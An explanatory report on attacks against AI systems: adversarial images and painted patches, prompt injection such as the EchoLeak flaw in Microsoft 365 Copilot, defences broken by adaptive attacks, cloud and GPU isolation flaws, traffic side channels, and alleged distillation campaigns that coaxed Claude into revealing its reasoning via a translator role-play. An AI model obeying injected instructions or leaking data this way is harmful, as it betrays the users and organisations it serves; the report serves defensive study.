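Some newer models do resist particular attacks better. According to *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), an established attack succeeded about 69 percent of the time against two small GPT-4.1 models, but only 33 and 47 percent of the time against two small GPT-5 models. These rates depend on the attack as well as the model, so testing with only one attack can make a model look much safer than it is. Against GPT-5.4, one older method succeeded 29.1 percent of the time, while Nie and colleagues reached 77.2 percent with the same substitutes and the same limit on changes.

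The altered pictures can also still fool a model after being uploaded to a public website. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows GPT-5, Gemini and Claude misdescribing pictures submitted through their browser interfaces. These are selected examples, so they do not show how often the attack succeeds.

### From image files to painted objects

All these attackers edited the file the model received. An enemy who paints a launcher can change only the part of the picture the launcher fills, and cannot control the camera's distance or angle, or the light.

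In the simple model, if the launcher fills 30 by 30 pixels, the enemy controls 2,700 values instead of 150,528. To move the score by the same 5.9, each value must change by 5.9 ÷ (2,700 × 0.01), or about 22 percent of the full range from black to white. People would notice a change that large, but paint can produce it. At twice the distance, the launcher fills a quarter as many pixels and the necessary change rises to 87 percent. At three times the distance, even turning every value from black to white would move the score by only 3. Real networks are more complex, but a pattern still needs enough pixels to have an effect.

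The taped stop sign mentioned earlier comes from *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), by Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues. Their stickers fooled one classifier in every laboratory picture and in 84.8 percent of video frames filmed from a moving car. However, a car approaches a sign from a fairly predictable direction, whereas a drone may see a launcher from any side.

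In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2022), Du, Chen and colleagues put printed patterns, called patches, on and near parked cars, which made an object detector significantly less effective at finding the cars from above. They identify lighting, weather, season and distance as obstacles to such attacks, especially on satellite images. The result makes the painted launcher more plausible, but parked cars are much easier to experiment on than a launcher that moves between positions in wartime.

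The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, started a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) because existing defences protected only against specific attacks chosen in advance (DARPA, 2019). GARD produced tools for testing defences, including APRICOT, a public dataset for studying how physical patches affect object detectors, according to DARPA's *GARD*. The agency passed defensive technology from the programme to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office in 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). DARPA's account of GARD describes its aims and tools but gives no measured success rates for its defences.

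DARPA's *SABER*, which describes the later programme Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness, states that nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, and that the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". Earlier demonstrations mostly took place in laboratories where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025).

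SABER is meant to test whole systems under more realistic conditions. Under its 24-month plan, a team attacks self-driving ground vehicles first and then drones. The vehicles carry cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and the drones carry ordinary and thermal cameras. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the team must consider effects on more than one sensor. For example, a painted pattern that fools an ordinary camera may not affect a thermal image.

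Nathaniel Bastian, SABER's manager, says in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work focused too much on the model, when an enemy could also attack sensors, data links or the surroundings. In February 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* reported a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems to develop techniques and tools for SABER. Both articles describe SABER's plans, so they don't show how well such attacks work in the field.

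In *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a National Academies committee that advised the US Air Force on testing AI concludes that existing studies consider attacks that need unimpeded access to a model, and that such attacks are unlikely to be practical against a protected Air Force system. But the committee warns in the same chapter that attacks developed on a more accessible model may transfer to the protected one, and that camouflage needs no access at all. Later experiments with substitute models strengthen that warning. The committee's claim that standard test datasets are inadequate for simulating attacks in the field is better supported than its doubts about practicality.

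### Prompt injection

A language model is even easier to reach than a drone's camera because it reads emails, web pages and files written by strangers. Prompt injection exploits this, and the attacker needs no gradient or substitute model because ordinary sentences can be enough.

Language models are vulnerable because they receive instructions and data through the same channel. The developer's instructions, the employee's question and the text of an email all become tokens in one sequence, and the model uses the whole sequence to predict the next token. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give a user's request priority over instructions in a document, but clever wording can overcome this learned tendency.

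Database programmers once had a similar problem, when people typed commands into forms meant for names. They solved it by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. Nobody has found an equally clean separation for language models, because an assistant that summarises an email has to let the email influence what it writes.

In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed a flaw of this kind, called EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a cloud assistant that searches a company's emails and files. An attacker could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked a related question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with confidential files and follow the instructions to put confidential text into a web link, which the employee's browser opened automatically, without a click. The researchers got past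 Microsoft's filter against injected instructions. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers, so EchoLeak shows that a live service was vulnerable but isn't evidence of a real theft.

Attack success rates in agent tests vary widely. In August 2025 Anthropic tested a version of Claude that operates a web browser. Attacks succeeded 23.6 percent of the time without new safeguards and 11.2 percent with them. That November the company reported a rate of about 1 percent for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, but warned that the remaining risk was meaningful. Anthropic designed and ran both tests and used different attacks in each, so the improvement may be smaller than the drop in reported rates.

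*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition in which participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 agents. Over 60,000 attempts succeeded, about 3.3 percent. That rate is still a risk for a company that receives thousands of emails from strangers every day, because an attacker would have a 29 percent chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts and a 97 percent chance in a hundred.

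### Training against attacks

Adversarial training adds altered pictures, with their correct labels, to a model's training data. In early handwriting experiments, Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut the error rate on altered digits from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. The model also became slightly more accurate on normal digits. When it misread an altered digit, its average confidence was still 81.4 percent, so users could not rely on low confidence scores to spot errors.

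On harder tasks, adversarial training can lower a model's accuracy on unaltered inputs. Madry, Makelov and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), trained a classifier on small colour photographs. With ordinary training, it classified 95.2 percent of unaltered pictures correctly. With adversarial training, its accuracy was 87.3 percent on unaltered pictures and 45.8 percent under a strong attack. At those rates, an air force using the adversarially trained model would get about 790 more mistakes in every 10,000 ordinary pictures, and the model would still fail on most of the altered ones. The National Academies committee also observed that performance often falls as robustness rises, and advised the Air Force to fund research into the trade-off under operational conditions.

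### A guarantee, and how little it covers

Randomized smoothing offers a mathematical guarantee. The defender adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes the most common label. A small change to the original picture has little effect on the overall vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed that the winning label cannot change as long as the alteration is smaller than

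R = (s ÷ 2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here s is the standard deviation of the noise, pA is the probability of the winning label, and pB is the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With s = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01,

R = 0.25 × (2.326 − (−2.326)) ≈ 1.16

If the vote is closer, with pA = 0.8 and pB = 0.2, R falls to 0.42. More noise raises R for the same vote but also makes the pictures harder to classify. The defender has to estimate the probabilities by running the model many times for every picture, which takes a lot of computation for a busy service. The guarantee also applies to the winning label whether or not it is correct.

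R limits the total size of the alteration, calculated by squaring the change to each value, adding up the squares and taking the square root. Changing all 150,528 values by a single step gives √150,528 ÷ 255, or about 1.52, which is more than 1.16. The painted launcher at the closest distance above would have a total of about 11. So the guarantee, though sound, covers neither attack. Other methods can guarantee a label against any change within one small area, which suits patch attacks better. The National Academies committee notes that such guarantees have usually made models slower and less accurate, though newer designs have reduced these drawbacks.

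### Filters and limits on actions

A service can also screen inputs before they reach the model. A filter might blur a picture to remove fine alterations, or look for instructions in an email. Filters cost little to run and stop careless attackers, but an attacker who has the same filter can use it to search for a picture that still deceives the model after blurring. EchoLeak is an example of a similar problem with text.

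Limiting what an agent may do, which Hu and colleagues recommend as a defense against backdoors, is more dependable than filtering. EchoLeak worked only because Copilot could read email from strangers, search confidential files and cause a browser to contact an outside server. Removing any one of these abilities would have stopped the theft, but it would also have made the assistant less useful. A sales department, for example, has little use for an assistant that cannot read mail from outside the company. Asking a person to approve every risky action keeps the abilities but adds work, and people who see dozens of requests a day may approve them without reading them.

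When an image service only marks vehicles, an air force can compare the marks with thermal images and have analysts check some of the pictures in which the model marked none.

### Why defences need informed attackers

Many defences have looked strong only because their designers tested them against attacks that were not adapted to them. For example, a defence that rounds pixel values can make the gradient useless, so an ordinary gradient attack fails. The model may still misread almost the same pictures, and an attacker who knows about the rounding can calculate the gradient using a smooth approximation of it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine new defences and found that seven relied on this kind of effect. They broke six of these completely and one partly.

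Adapting attacks to specific defences has also worked against language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues did this for 12 defences against prompt injection and attempts to get around a model's safety training. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences. In the results originally reported for most of the 12, attacks had success rates near zero.

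GARD's manager compares the field with cryptography, where experts publish their methods and invite others to break them (MeriTalk). Cryptographers assume that the enemy knows everything about a system except the key. Nobody has found an equivalent of the key that would keep an image classifier safe once everything else about it is public.

An armed force may still want to keep its models secret, since secrecy makes an attack harder to prepare. The National Academies committee suggests considering "battle reserve" models, presumably ones that a force holds back until a war so that the enemy cannot study them. The transfer experiments show that this protection would be limited, because an enemy who has never seen the reserve model can prepare patterns on substitute models, and some of these may work the first time the reserve model is used.

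## Security tests of the cloud platforms that run AI

A model stays secret only as long as outsiders can't access the machines that hold it. Security researchers test this by opening accounts on commercial platforms and trying to bypass the protections, stopping once they can prove that they could have accessed another customer's data. They usually give the company time to fix the flaw before they publish. A successful test does not show that an attacker had already found the same flaw.

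### Model files that carry code

Many hosting companies run models that their customers upload, which is risky because loading a model file can run code stored in it. For years, people usually saved models built with PyTorch, a popular programming toolkit, in Python's pickle format. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding whatever the programmer saved. Loading the file carries out those instructions, which can call other functions on the computer, including one that opens a connection to an attacker, so someone who downloads a model to try it may be running a stranger's program.

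Hugging Face, a company with a popular public library of models, also runs models for its users. In 2024 the cloud security company Wiz copied GPT-2, an old open model, added a hidden program and uploaded the result. The program started as soon as Hugging Face's servers loaded the file. The researchers then used a common misconfiguration to take on the identity of the machine running the program, which gave them access to passwords and keys that could have led to other customers' models. Hugging Face scanned files in the pickle format and marked the ones it considered dangerous, but it still ran them because many of its users depended on the format.

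Wiz also tested the part of Hugging Face that hosts small applications. The platform kept many customers' finished applications in one internal store. Code that ran while the platform was building an application could overwrite anything in that store, so an attacker could have replaced other customers' applications with altered versions. Wiz and Hugging Face worked together on fixes. The researchers recommended preventing models from obtaining the machine's identity and requiring a login even for internal stores.

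Safetensors, the other leading format on Hugging Face, stores only data. The file starts with a header that gives the name, size and position of each table of weights, and the rest is numbers, which the loading program copies into memory without running any code. This removes the danger of pickle, but a stranger's model can still contain a backdoor in its weights, and some models come with separate program files that users have to run.

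### Containers and tenant isolation

Customers of Replicate, another hosting service, upload a whole container with the model, its software libraries and the program that runs it. A safer file format would not have protected Replicate, because the platform has to run strangers' code and rely on the container to confine that code.

Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes how researchers uploaded a malicious container to Replicate in January 2024. The container shared a network connection with a trusted helper program that fetched customers' requests and sent back the answers. The helper's traffic was unencrypted, so the researchers could read it and insert their own commands, which gave them access to a queue of requests from many customers. Without touching anyone else's data, they intercepted a request from a second account of their own and showed that they could change the answer.

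Replicate's staff explain the mistake in *Shared network vulnerability disclosure* (nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke, 2024). They knew that the internal traffic was unencrypted, but thought that the isolation between containers gave them time to fix it. They had missed that the model and the helper shared a network. On 2 February 2024, just over two weeks after the first report and less than a day after consulting the researchers, they removed the network privileges that the attack needed. They have encrypted the traffic since 20 February, and they found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

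The slides *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben Sasson, 2025) describe a container escape on Replicate, in which code inside a container got access to the files of the machine underneath. From there, the researchers reached the queue again. Replicate had closed one hole in the container, but anyone who found another could still get to customers' requests.

The same researchers tested SAP AI Core, which companies use to train and run models with their business data. In July 2024, they reported that a customer who started an ordinary training job could gain administrator rights over the shared cluster and read other customers' keys for outside cloud services. SAP had fixed the flaws by then.

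A year later, Wiz found a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which many providers use to connect containers to graphics processors. The toolkit runs a set-up step on the host machine with full privileges, and this step accepted settings from the container being set up. A malicious container could therefore take over the host. On a shared machine, the attacker could then steal or alter every other customer's data and models, according to Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*. The flaw, CVE-2025-23266, scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity. Wiz reported it to NVIDIA on 17 May 2025, and NVIDIA published a bulletin on 15 July. Version 1.17.8 of the toolkit fixes it. Hiding a server from the internet does not prevent the attack, because it arrives inside a container that the owner or a customer chooses to run.

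On 18 July 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) rated the flaw's technical impact "total" and listed exploitation as "none" in an assessment included in MITRE's public record, *CVE-2025-23266*. The assessment reflects what was known three days after NVIDIA's bulletin and does not rule out later attacks on machines whose owners were slow to update. The researchers ran their published demonstration on a test machine, so it does not establish which commercial services an attacker could have entered this way.

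Wiz concludes that a container should never be the only barrier between customers. A virtual machine is a stronger barrier because it has its own copy of the operating system's core. An attacker who escapes from a container inside it still has to break out of the virtual machine to reach other customers. Virtual machines take more memory and start more slowly, which matters for a platform that runs thousands of small models for a few seconds each.

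The problem persisted after these repairs. *Your Space is My Zone* (Gu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines AI applications on platforms such as Hugging Face and reports that they often come from untrusted developers and have weak isolation and misconfigurations.

### Data left in graphics memory

A customer who shares a graphics processor may also be able to read data that another customer left in it. Each of the processor's many compute units has a small, fast local memory for numbers that a program is about to reuse. Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) show in *LeftoverLocals* that some processors from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm did not clear this memory between programs, so the next program could read whatever the last one had left.

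On the AMD card they used for their main test, this came to

84 compute units × 65,536 bytes ≈ 5.5 megabytes (MB)

each time a program ran on the processor. The language model they spied on had about 33 layers, so one query leaked about 33 × 5.5, or 181 MB. Part of this was weights, from which an attacker could recognise which open model the victim was using and download a copy. The attacker then only had to catch the 4 kilobytes of numbers that entered the last layer. Multiplying them by the last layer's weights, which are public for an open model, gave the token that the victim was about to see.

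The researchers recovered another user's conversation this way, with only occasional missing, repeated or wrong words. They had replaced one of the victim program's calculation routines with one that used local memory more typically, so attacking the unmodified program would have taken more work.

The remedy is to clear the memory before anyone else's program can run. One AMD driver cleared it as a separate job, so an attacker's program could run before that job did. By February 2024, Apple had fixed its newest chips, Qualcomm had issued a patch for some devices, and AMD was still investigating. NVIDIA, which makes most of the graphics processors used for AI in the cloud, said its products were unaffected. Sorensen and Khlaaf think many cloud services were probably safe anyway, because providers tend to give each customer a whole processor or a fixed part of one. They could not confirm this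 because providers publish little about their systems.

### Flipping bits in a model's weights

An attacker who shares a processor with another customer may be able to change that customer's data as well as read it. Memory chips store bits as electrical charge in rows of cells. Rapidly reading one row many thousands of times can disturb the charge in nearby rows and turn a 0 into a 1. This attack, called Rowhammer, has worked on ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first to demonstrate it on a separate graphics card, NVIDIA's A6000, which some clouds rent out. Hammering four sections of the card's memory flipped only eight bits.

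A single flip can ruin a model because of the way computers store weights. In a common 16-bit format, a normal number is

value = ± 2^(E − 15) × (1 + M ÷ 1,024)

where E takes five bits and M takes ten. A weight of 0.03125 has E = 10 and M = 0. The highest bit of E is worth 16, so if it changes from 0 to 1, E becomes 26 and the weight becomes 2¹¹, or 2,048. The weight is now 65,536 times as large and drowns out everything around it. A flip in M does much less. The two such flips that the researchers tried could change a weight by about 6 percent at most, and accuracy hardly moved.

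Flipping the highest bit of E cut the average accuracy of five image classifiers from 71.3 percent to 0.1 percent, no better than random guessing among the test's 1,000 labels. The researchers tried up to 50 positions in each model and reported the worst result, but on average eight attempts were enough to eliminate almost all accuracy. An owner would notice such a large drop, so the attack is better suited to sabotage than to covert deception.

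The attack worked only if the attacker and the victim took turns on one processor, the victim's software reused freed memory in a predictable way, and error correction was off. Error correction stores a check code with the data so that the processor can repair a flipped bit. NVIDIA recommended turning it on as the main defence, although this slowed AI programs by 3 to 10 percent and took up about 6.5 percent of the memory.

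That advice lasted about a year. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, found a much more intense way of hammering, which produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA cards, compared with 16 per gigabyte for the 2025 attack. Error correction on these cards appears to work on blocks of 16 bytes. It repairs one flipped bit in a block and detects two, but three can get past it. If n flips land at random among N blocks, the number of blocks hit twice is about

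n² ÷ (2N)

Doubling the flips therefore quadruples the failures. On the A5000, the most vulnerable card, the team counted about 94,400 flips in a quarter of a gigabyte, which is 16.8 million blocks. The formula predicts about 265 double flips. The team found 306, plus two triple flips. At the 2025 rate, an attacker would expect about two double flips per million gigabytes.

With error correction on, the A6000 had an uncorrectable error about once an hour. Each error stopped every program on the card until somebody reset the card. If a reset takes 0.3 hours, the card is unavailable about 23 percent of the time. The researchers also used the bit flips to take control of the computer that housed the card. Finding suitable bits took four days, and the final step took less than two minutes.

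The attack failed on the tested processors with high-bandwidth memory, the kind used in NVIDIA's A100 and H100 server chips, and on newer cards with the same kind of memory as the A6000. Large models usually run on server chips, so the danger is greater for smaller models on cheaper cards. The team told NVIDIA in April 2026 and kept the results secret until late August, when NVIDIA planned to publish a security notice. Lin and colleagues recommend stronger error correction and memory that counts how often a program activates each row. Meanwhile, operators can watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, though the card's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

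### What encrypted traffic reveals

An eavesdropper on the network needs no account on the platform. Encryption hides the text of a conversation, but it barely changes the length:

size of encrypted message = size of original message + a constant

Chatbots usually send an answer in pieces as the model writes it, so anyone who can watch the connection can see the size of each piece and the pauses between pieces. Answers on the same subject tend to produce similar patterns.

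In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether these patterns reveal the subject of a conversation. They had a language model write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models. They mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions, recorded the encrypted traffic and trained classifiers to identify the conversations about money laundering.

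If only one conversation in about 10,000 were on the chosen subject, a spy using the classifiers could catch an estimated 20 percent of those conversations without a false alarm for 17 of the 28 models. For eight models, the estimate was 50 percent.

The study reported no false alarms, but its other figures fit a test with only about 2,340 unrelated questions. One false alarm among them would mean 4.3 per 10,000 conversations. If one conversation in 10,000 is about the subject, a spy who catches 20 percent of the real cases finds only 0.2 per 10,000, so about 4 percent of the alarms (0.2 ÷ 4.5) would be correct. The experiment proves that the traffic leaks the subject, but it was too small to show that a government could search a whole country's traffic and trust the results. McDonald and Bar Or acknowledge that they extrapolated, and point out that a spy with more training data, or several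 conversations from the same person, could do better.

OpenAI and Microsoft responded by adding text of random length to each piece of an answer. In a test on one Microsoft-hosted model, this lowered the classifier's score from 97.5 to 92.9 percent. The score combines the share of target conversations the classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are right. The researchers think this probably removes the practical risk from current attacks. Sending at least five tokens at a time removed most of the risk for most of the models they tried, but it makes the answer appear in bursts. Adding fake messages keeps the text smooth but doubles or triples the traffic.

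### How confidential computing works

Most of the attacks on shared machines succeed because whoever controls the host can read its customers' memory. Confidential computing is designed to prevent this, so that a developer can, for example, run a model on a rented machine without letting the cloud provider see its weights.

1. **Encrypted memory.** The processor sets up a protected virtual machine and encrypts its memory with a key that never leaves the chip. The provider's own software can start and stop the virtual machine, but finds only scrambled data if it looks inside.

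2. **Measured start-up.** Before each piece of software starts, the system calculates its hash and adds it to a running record: new record = hash(old record, hash of next piece). Changing any piece, or the order in which they start, changes the final record.

3. **Remote proof.** The developer sends a random number. The chip signs this number and the record with a secret key that traces back to the chip's maker. The developer checks the signature and compares the record with the one that its approved software should produce. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old proof.

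4. **Release of the key.** Only after these checks does the developer send the key that decrypts the weights, over a connection that ends inside the protected machine.

A graphics processor must supply its own proof before it receives the weights. NVIDIA's H100 blocks outside access to the memory in its package and encrypts data passing between the chip and the main processor, but it does not encrypt the memory itself.

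*Confidential LLM Inference* found that the extra encryption reduced an H100's output by 4 to 8 percent, and that the loss shrank with larger batches and longer inputs. At a loss of 6 percent, a service that needs 100 processors would need about 106. This is a modest expense for a developer with valuable weights, but protected hardware also makes faults harder to diagnose.

### Physical attacks on protected machines

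*Battering RAM*, one of two attacks in 2025 that relied on access to the hardware, broke protections from both Intel and AMD. Researchers from KU Leuven, the University of Birmingham and Durham University built a small circuit board for about $50 and placed it between a server's processor and its memory. The board behaved normally during the start-up checks and later redirected the processor to different memory locations. The attack worked on DDR4, an older type of memory.

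*TEE.fail*, by a team mainly from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, extended physical attacks to the newer DDR5 memory with equipment that cost under $1,000. The team recorded encrypted data on its way to the memory. The same data at the same address was always encrypted to the same result, and these repetitions eventually revealed secret keys, including keys used to sign remote proofs. With a stolen signing key, an attacker can fake the third step and persuade a developer to send its weights to an unprotected machine. The team showed that the attack could also undermine the proofs for NVIDIA's processors.

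Intel and AMD do not promise that their products will prevent physical attacks of this kind. Developers can reduce the danger by accepting proofs only from machines that the provider confirms are in its guarded data centres, but they then have to trust the provider's staff again, at least those who can open a server.

| Attacker | Does confidential computing help? |
|---|---|
| Another customer who escapes from a container and takes over the host | Yes, if each customer has a separate protected machine |
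| A provider's administrator working remotely | Yes |
| A thief who copies the server's memory through its software | Yes |
| A technician who can attach equipment to the memory | Not reliably |
| A hacker who exploits a flaw in the developer's own software | No, because that software runs inside the protection |
| An eavesdropper who studies message sizes | No |

Lin and colleagues argue in the 2025 study that confidential computing should also stop one customer from flipping bits in another's model, because NVIDIA's version gives each protected machine whole graphics processors. They did not test this.

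### Why public counts of cloud flaws are too low

The NVIDIA flaw is listed as CVE-2025-23266 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue. NVIDIA had to tell everyone who ran the toolkit about the flaw because they had to install an update. Customers don't have to do anything to fix a flaw like Replicate's, so the company could have repaired it without disclosing it.

Microsoft and Google announced in 2024 that they would give CVE numbers to critical flaws in their cloud services even when customers need not act, but each company judges for itself which flaws are critical. A flaw without a CVE number cannot join CISA's official list of flaws that attackers have used, even if attackers have used it. In March 2026 that list had 1,551 entries, against 339,010 in the main US database of known flaws. Because the list can omit cloud flaws that attackers have used, a small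 number of cloud entries is poor evidence that few attacks on cloud platforms succeed.

Providers have some reason not to disclose flaws in their platforms, since attackers may use the information against a competitor that has the same flaw and has not fixed it. But if providers say nothing, that competitor does not learn about the flaw from them either. Cloud services often share open-source components, and the Atlantic Council found no system for checking whether a flaw in one provider's platform also exists in others. Customers who never hear of a flaw have no reason to search their logs for signs that somebody used it.

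Such gaps are becoming more important because AI systems are finding flaws faster. Google reported 20 flaws in popular open-source software that an AI agent had found and reproduced without human help. Anthropic and Mozilla used AI to find 22 flaws in the Firefox browser and wrote partial exploits for them. Neither project tested a cloud platform, but cloud platforms also depend on open-source software, and attackers can use similar tools. Maintainers of this software complain that they receive too many AI-written reports, many of them poor, and have to check them by hand.

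Sara Ann Brackett, who wrote the Atlantic Council brief, wants the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director to lead work on a shared source of data about cloud flaws, common misconfigurations and attackers' methods. She also worries about newer companies that rent out AI processors, which may have less experienced security teams than the large providers, and about customers so short of computing power that they accept weaker security to get it.

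## Reported campaigns to copy commercial models by distillation

Someone with enough accounts can distill a commercial model without exploiting a flaw in the cloud platform. American developers and US government agencies accuse Chinese companies of collecting hundreds of millions of answers this way. Almost all the public evidence comes from the accusers, because they hold the logs.

### The allegations in order

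The first developer accused was DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose reasoning model R1 came out in January 2025 and had apparently cost little to train. That month David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, as Nolan (2025) reported in *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'*.

In February 2026, three American developers accused Chinese companies of copying their models. OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek was using "new, obfuscated methods" to get around its defences, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*. Google alleged coordinated copying. Anthropic published the most detail, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It counted over 16 million exchanges (a prompt and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent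 accounts, and attributed them to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1 percent of the exchanges.

In April, Michael Kratsios described "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" in a White House memo, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that in June Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it had seen.

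On 8 September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also called Zhipu). The agencies believe that the companies have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Two days later, Anthropic named the same companies except StepFun, and added Xiaomi and SenseTime.

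The table gives Anthropic's figures. Those for September come from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

| Published in 2026 | Company | Period of the activity | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Not stated | Over 150,000 |
| February | Moonshot | Not stated | Over 3.4 million |
| February | MiniMax | Not stated | Over 13 million |
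| June | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million |
| September | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| September | Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| September | Zhipu | June to July | Over 3.4 million |

On 30 September OpenAI accused people associated with Moonshot of being central to a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. On 24 and 25 July, over 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that followed one extraction pattern. OpenAI later found more than 15,000 users who had sent similar prompts, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*.

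### How the companies allegedly got access

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Proxy services get around this by opening accounts elsewhere and reselling access to them, and they replace any account that Anthropic bans. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed requests meant for distillation with requests from unrelated customers.

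The agencies call these resellers "transfer stations" and describe several other routes. A company can send requests through a cloud provider that hosts the model, or through an aggregator, which offers many developers' models through one API and removes information about the user. It can also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among its staff. If a provider blocks one route, software switches to another.

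The methods alleged in ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) include using stolen credit cards and API keys, and buying transcripts of other people's conversations from resellers. A company that buys transcripts can train on Claude's answers without sending Claude a prompt.

Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and presented Claude's answers as coming from its own Kimi model. DeepSeek allegedly did much the same with customers who used its models through certain programming tools. According to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), some exchanges contained sensitive information about individuals and multinational companies. If the allegations are true, customers who had chosen a Chinese service also had their data sent to an American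 company. Anthropic did not know whether Moonshot had told its customers.

The operators also had to get Claude to reveal its reasoning. In Alibaba's alleged campaign, every request contained the same instruction. In another case, the operators asked Claude to act as a translator and put its preceding "working memory" into Japanese, according to Cadena 3's *Informe de Anthropic revela ataques de destilación por parte de empresas chinas*. Zhipu allegedly tried Anthropic's more advanced Fable model first, but found its defences harder to get past and turned to an older model.

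### Why each provider sees only part of a campaign

Suppose a company wants 1.2 million answers and divides its prompts equally among three American developers. It sends each developer's share in equal parts through the developer's own API, two cloud platforms and an aggregator. Each of these four routes then carries 100,000 requests per developer, or 1,000 per account if the company spreads them equally over 100 accounts.

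A developer that can examine only the traffic on its own API sees a twelfth of the campaign. It may not see the rest even when the requests go to its own model. AWS, for example, generally does not share Bedrock prompts with the model's developer. The cloud platform can see which of its accounts are busy, but not that similar accounts are busy elsewhere.

Per-account request limits do not help much either. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign reportedly sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of at most about 860 per account. A limit of 1,000 requests a day would not have stopped the average account.

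### What the agencies recommend

The agencies want developers to detect campaigns, give suspected copiers altered answers, and share what they learn.

Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists warning signs of distillation, including an account that is active around the clock, a new subscription that immediately reaches its maximum, and groups of accounts that behave alike. The agencies also recommend stronger checks of customers' identities. A legitimate business that runs automated jobs overnight would show some of the same signs.

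If a provider suspects that a customer is copying its model, it can vary the style of its answers, limit the depth of the reasoning, or move the customer to a weaker model without telling them. These measures can also affect innocent customers. Suppose that 4,000 of a provider's 1 million accounts belong to a campaign, and that its detector flags 90 percent of those and 1 percent of the others. It would flag 3,600 accounts in the campaign and 9,960 innocent ones, so almost three-quarters of the accounts that secretly received worse answers would be innocent.

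The agencies advise providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when they change a model's responses, because an evaluator might otherwise unknowingly test the weakened version. The benefit of changing responses is also uncertain. Jiang's student models learned about as well from reworded answers, and the agencies report that the Chinese companies check the quality of the answers they collect to spot such countermeasures.

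The recommendation to **share intelligence** addresses the main weakness of the other two, though it requires competitors to exchange data about their customers. If the three developers and two cloud platforms in the example above compared network addresses, request times and volumes, they could recognise one campaign where each had seen a few busy customers. Anthropic and OpenAI say they already share such information.

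### What the attribution rests on

Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns "with high confidence", using network addresses, request metadata, details of the operators' infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. Its post does not include the addresses, the account records or the names of the companies that confirmed its findings, so outsiders cannot repeat the work. One reason to withhold such material is that it would show the operators how to avoid detection.

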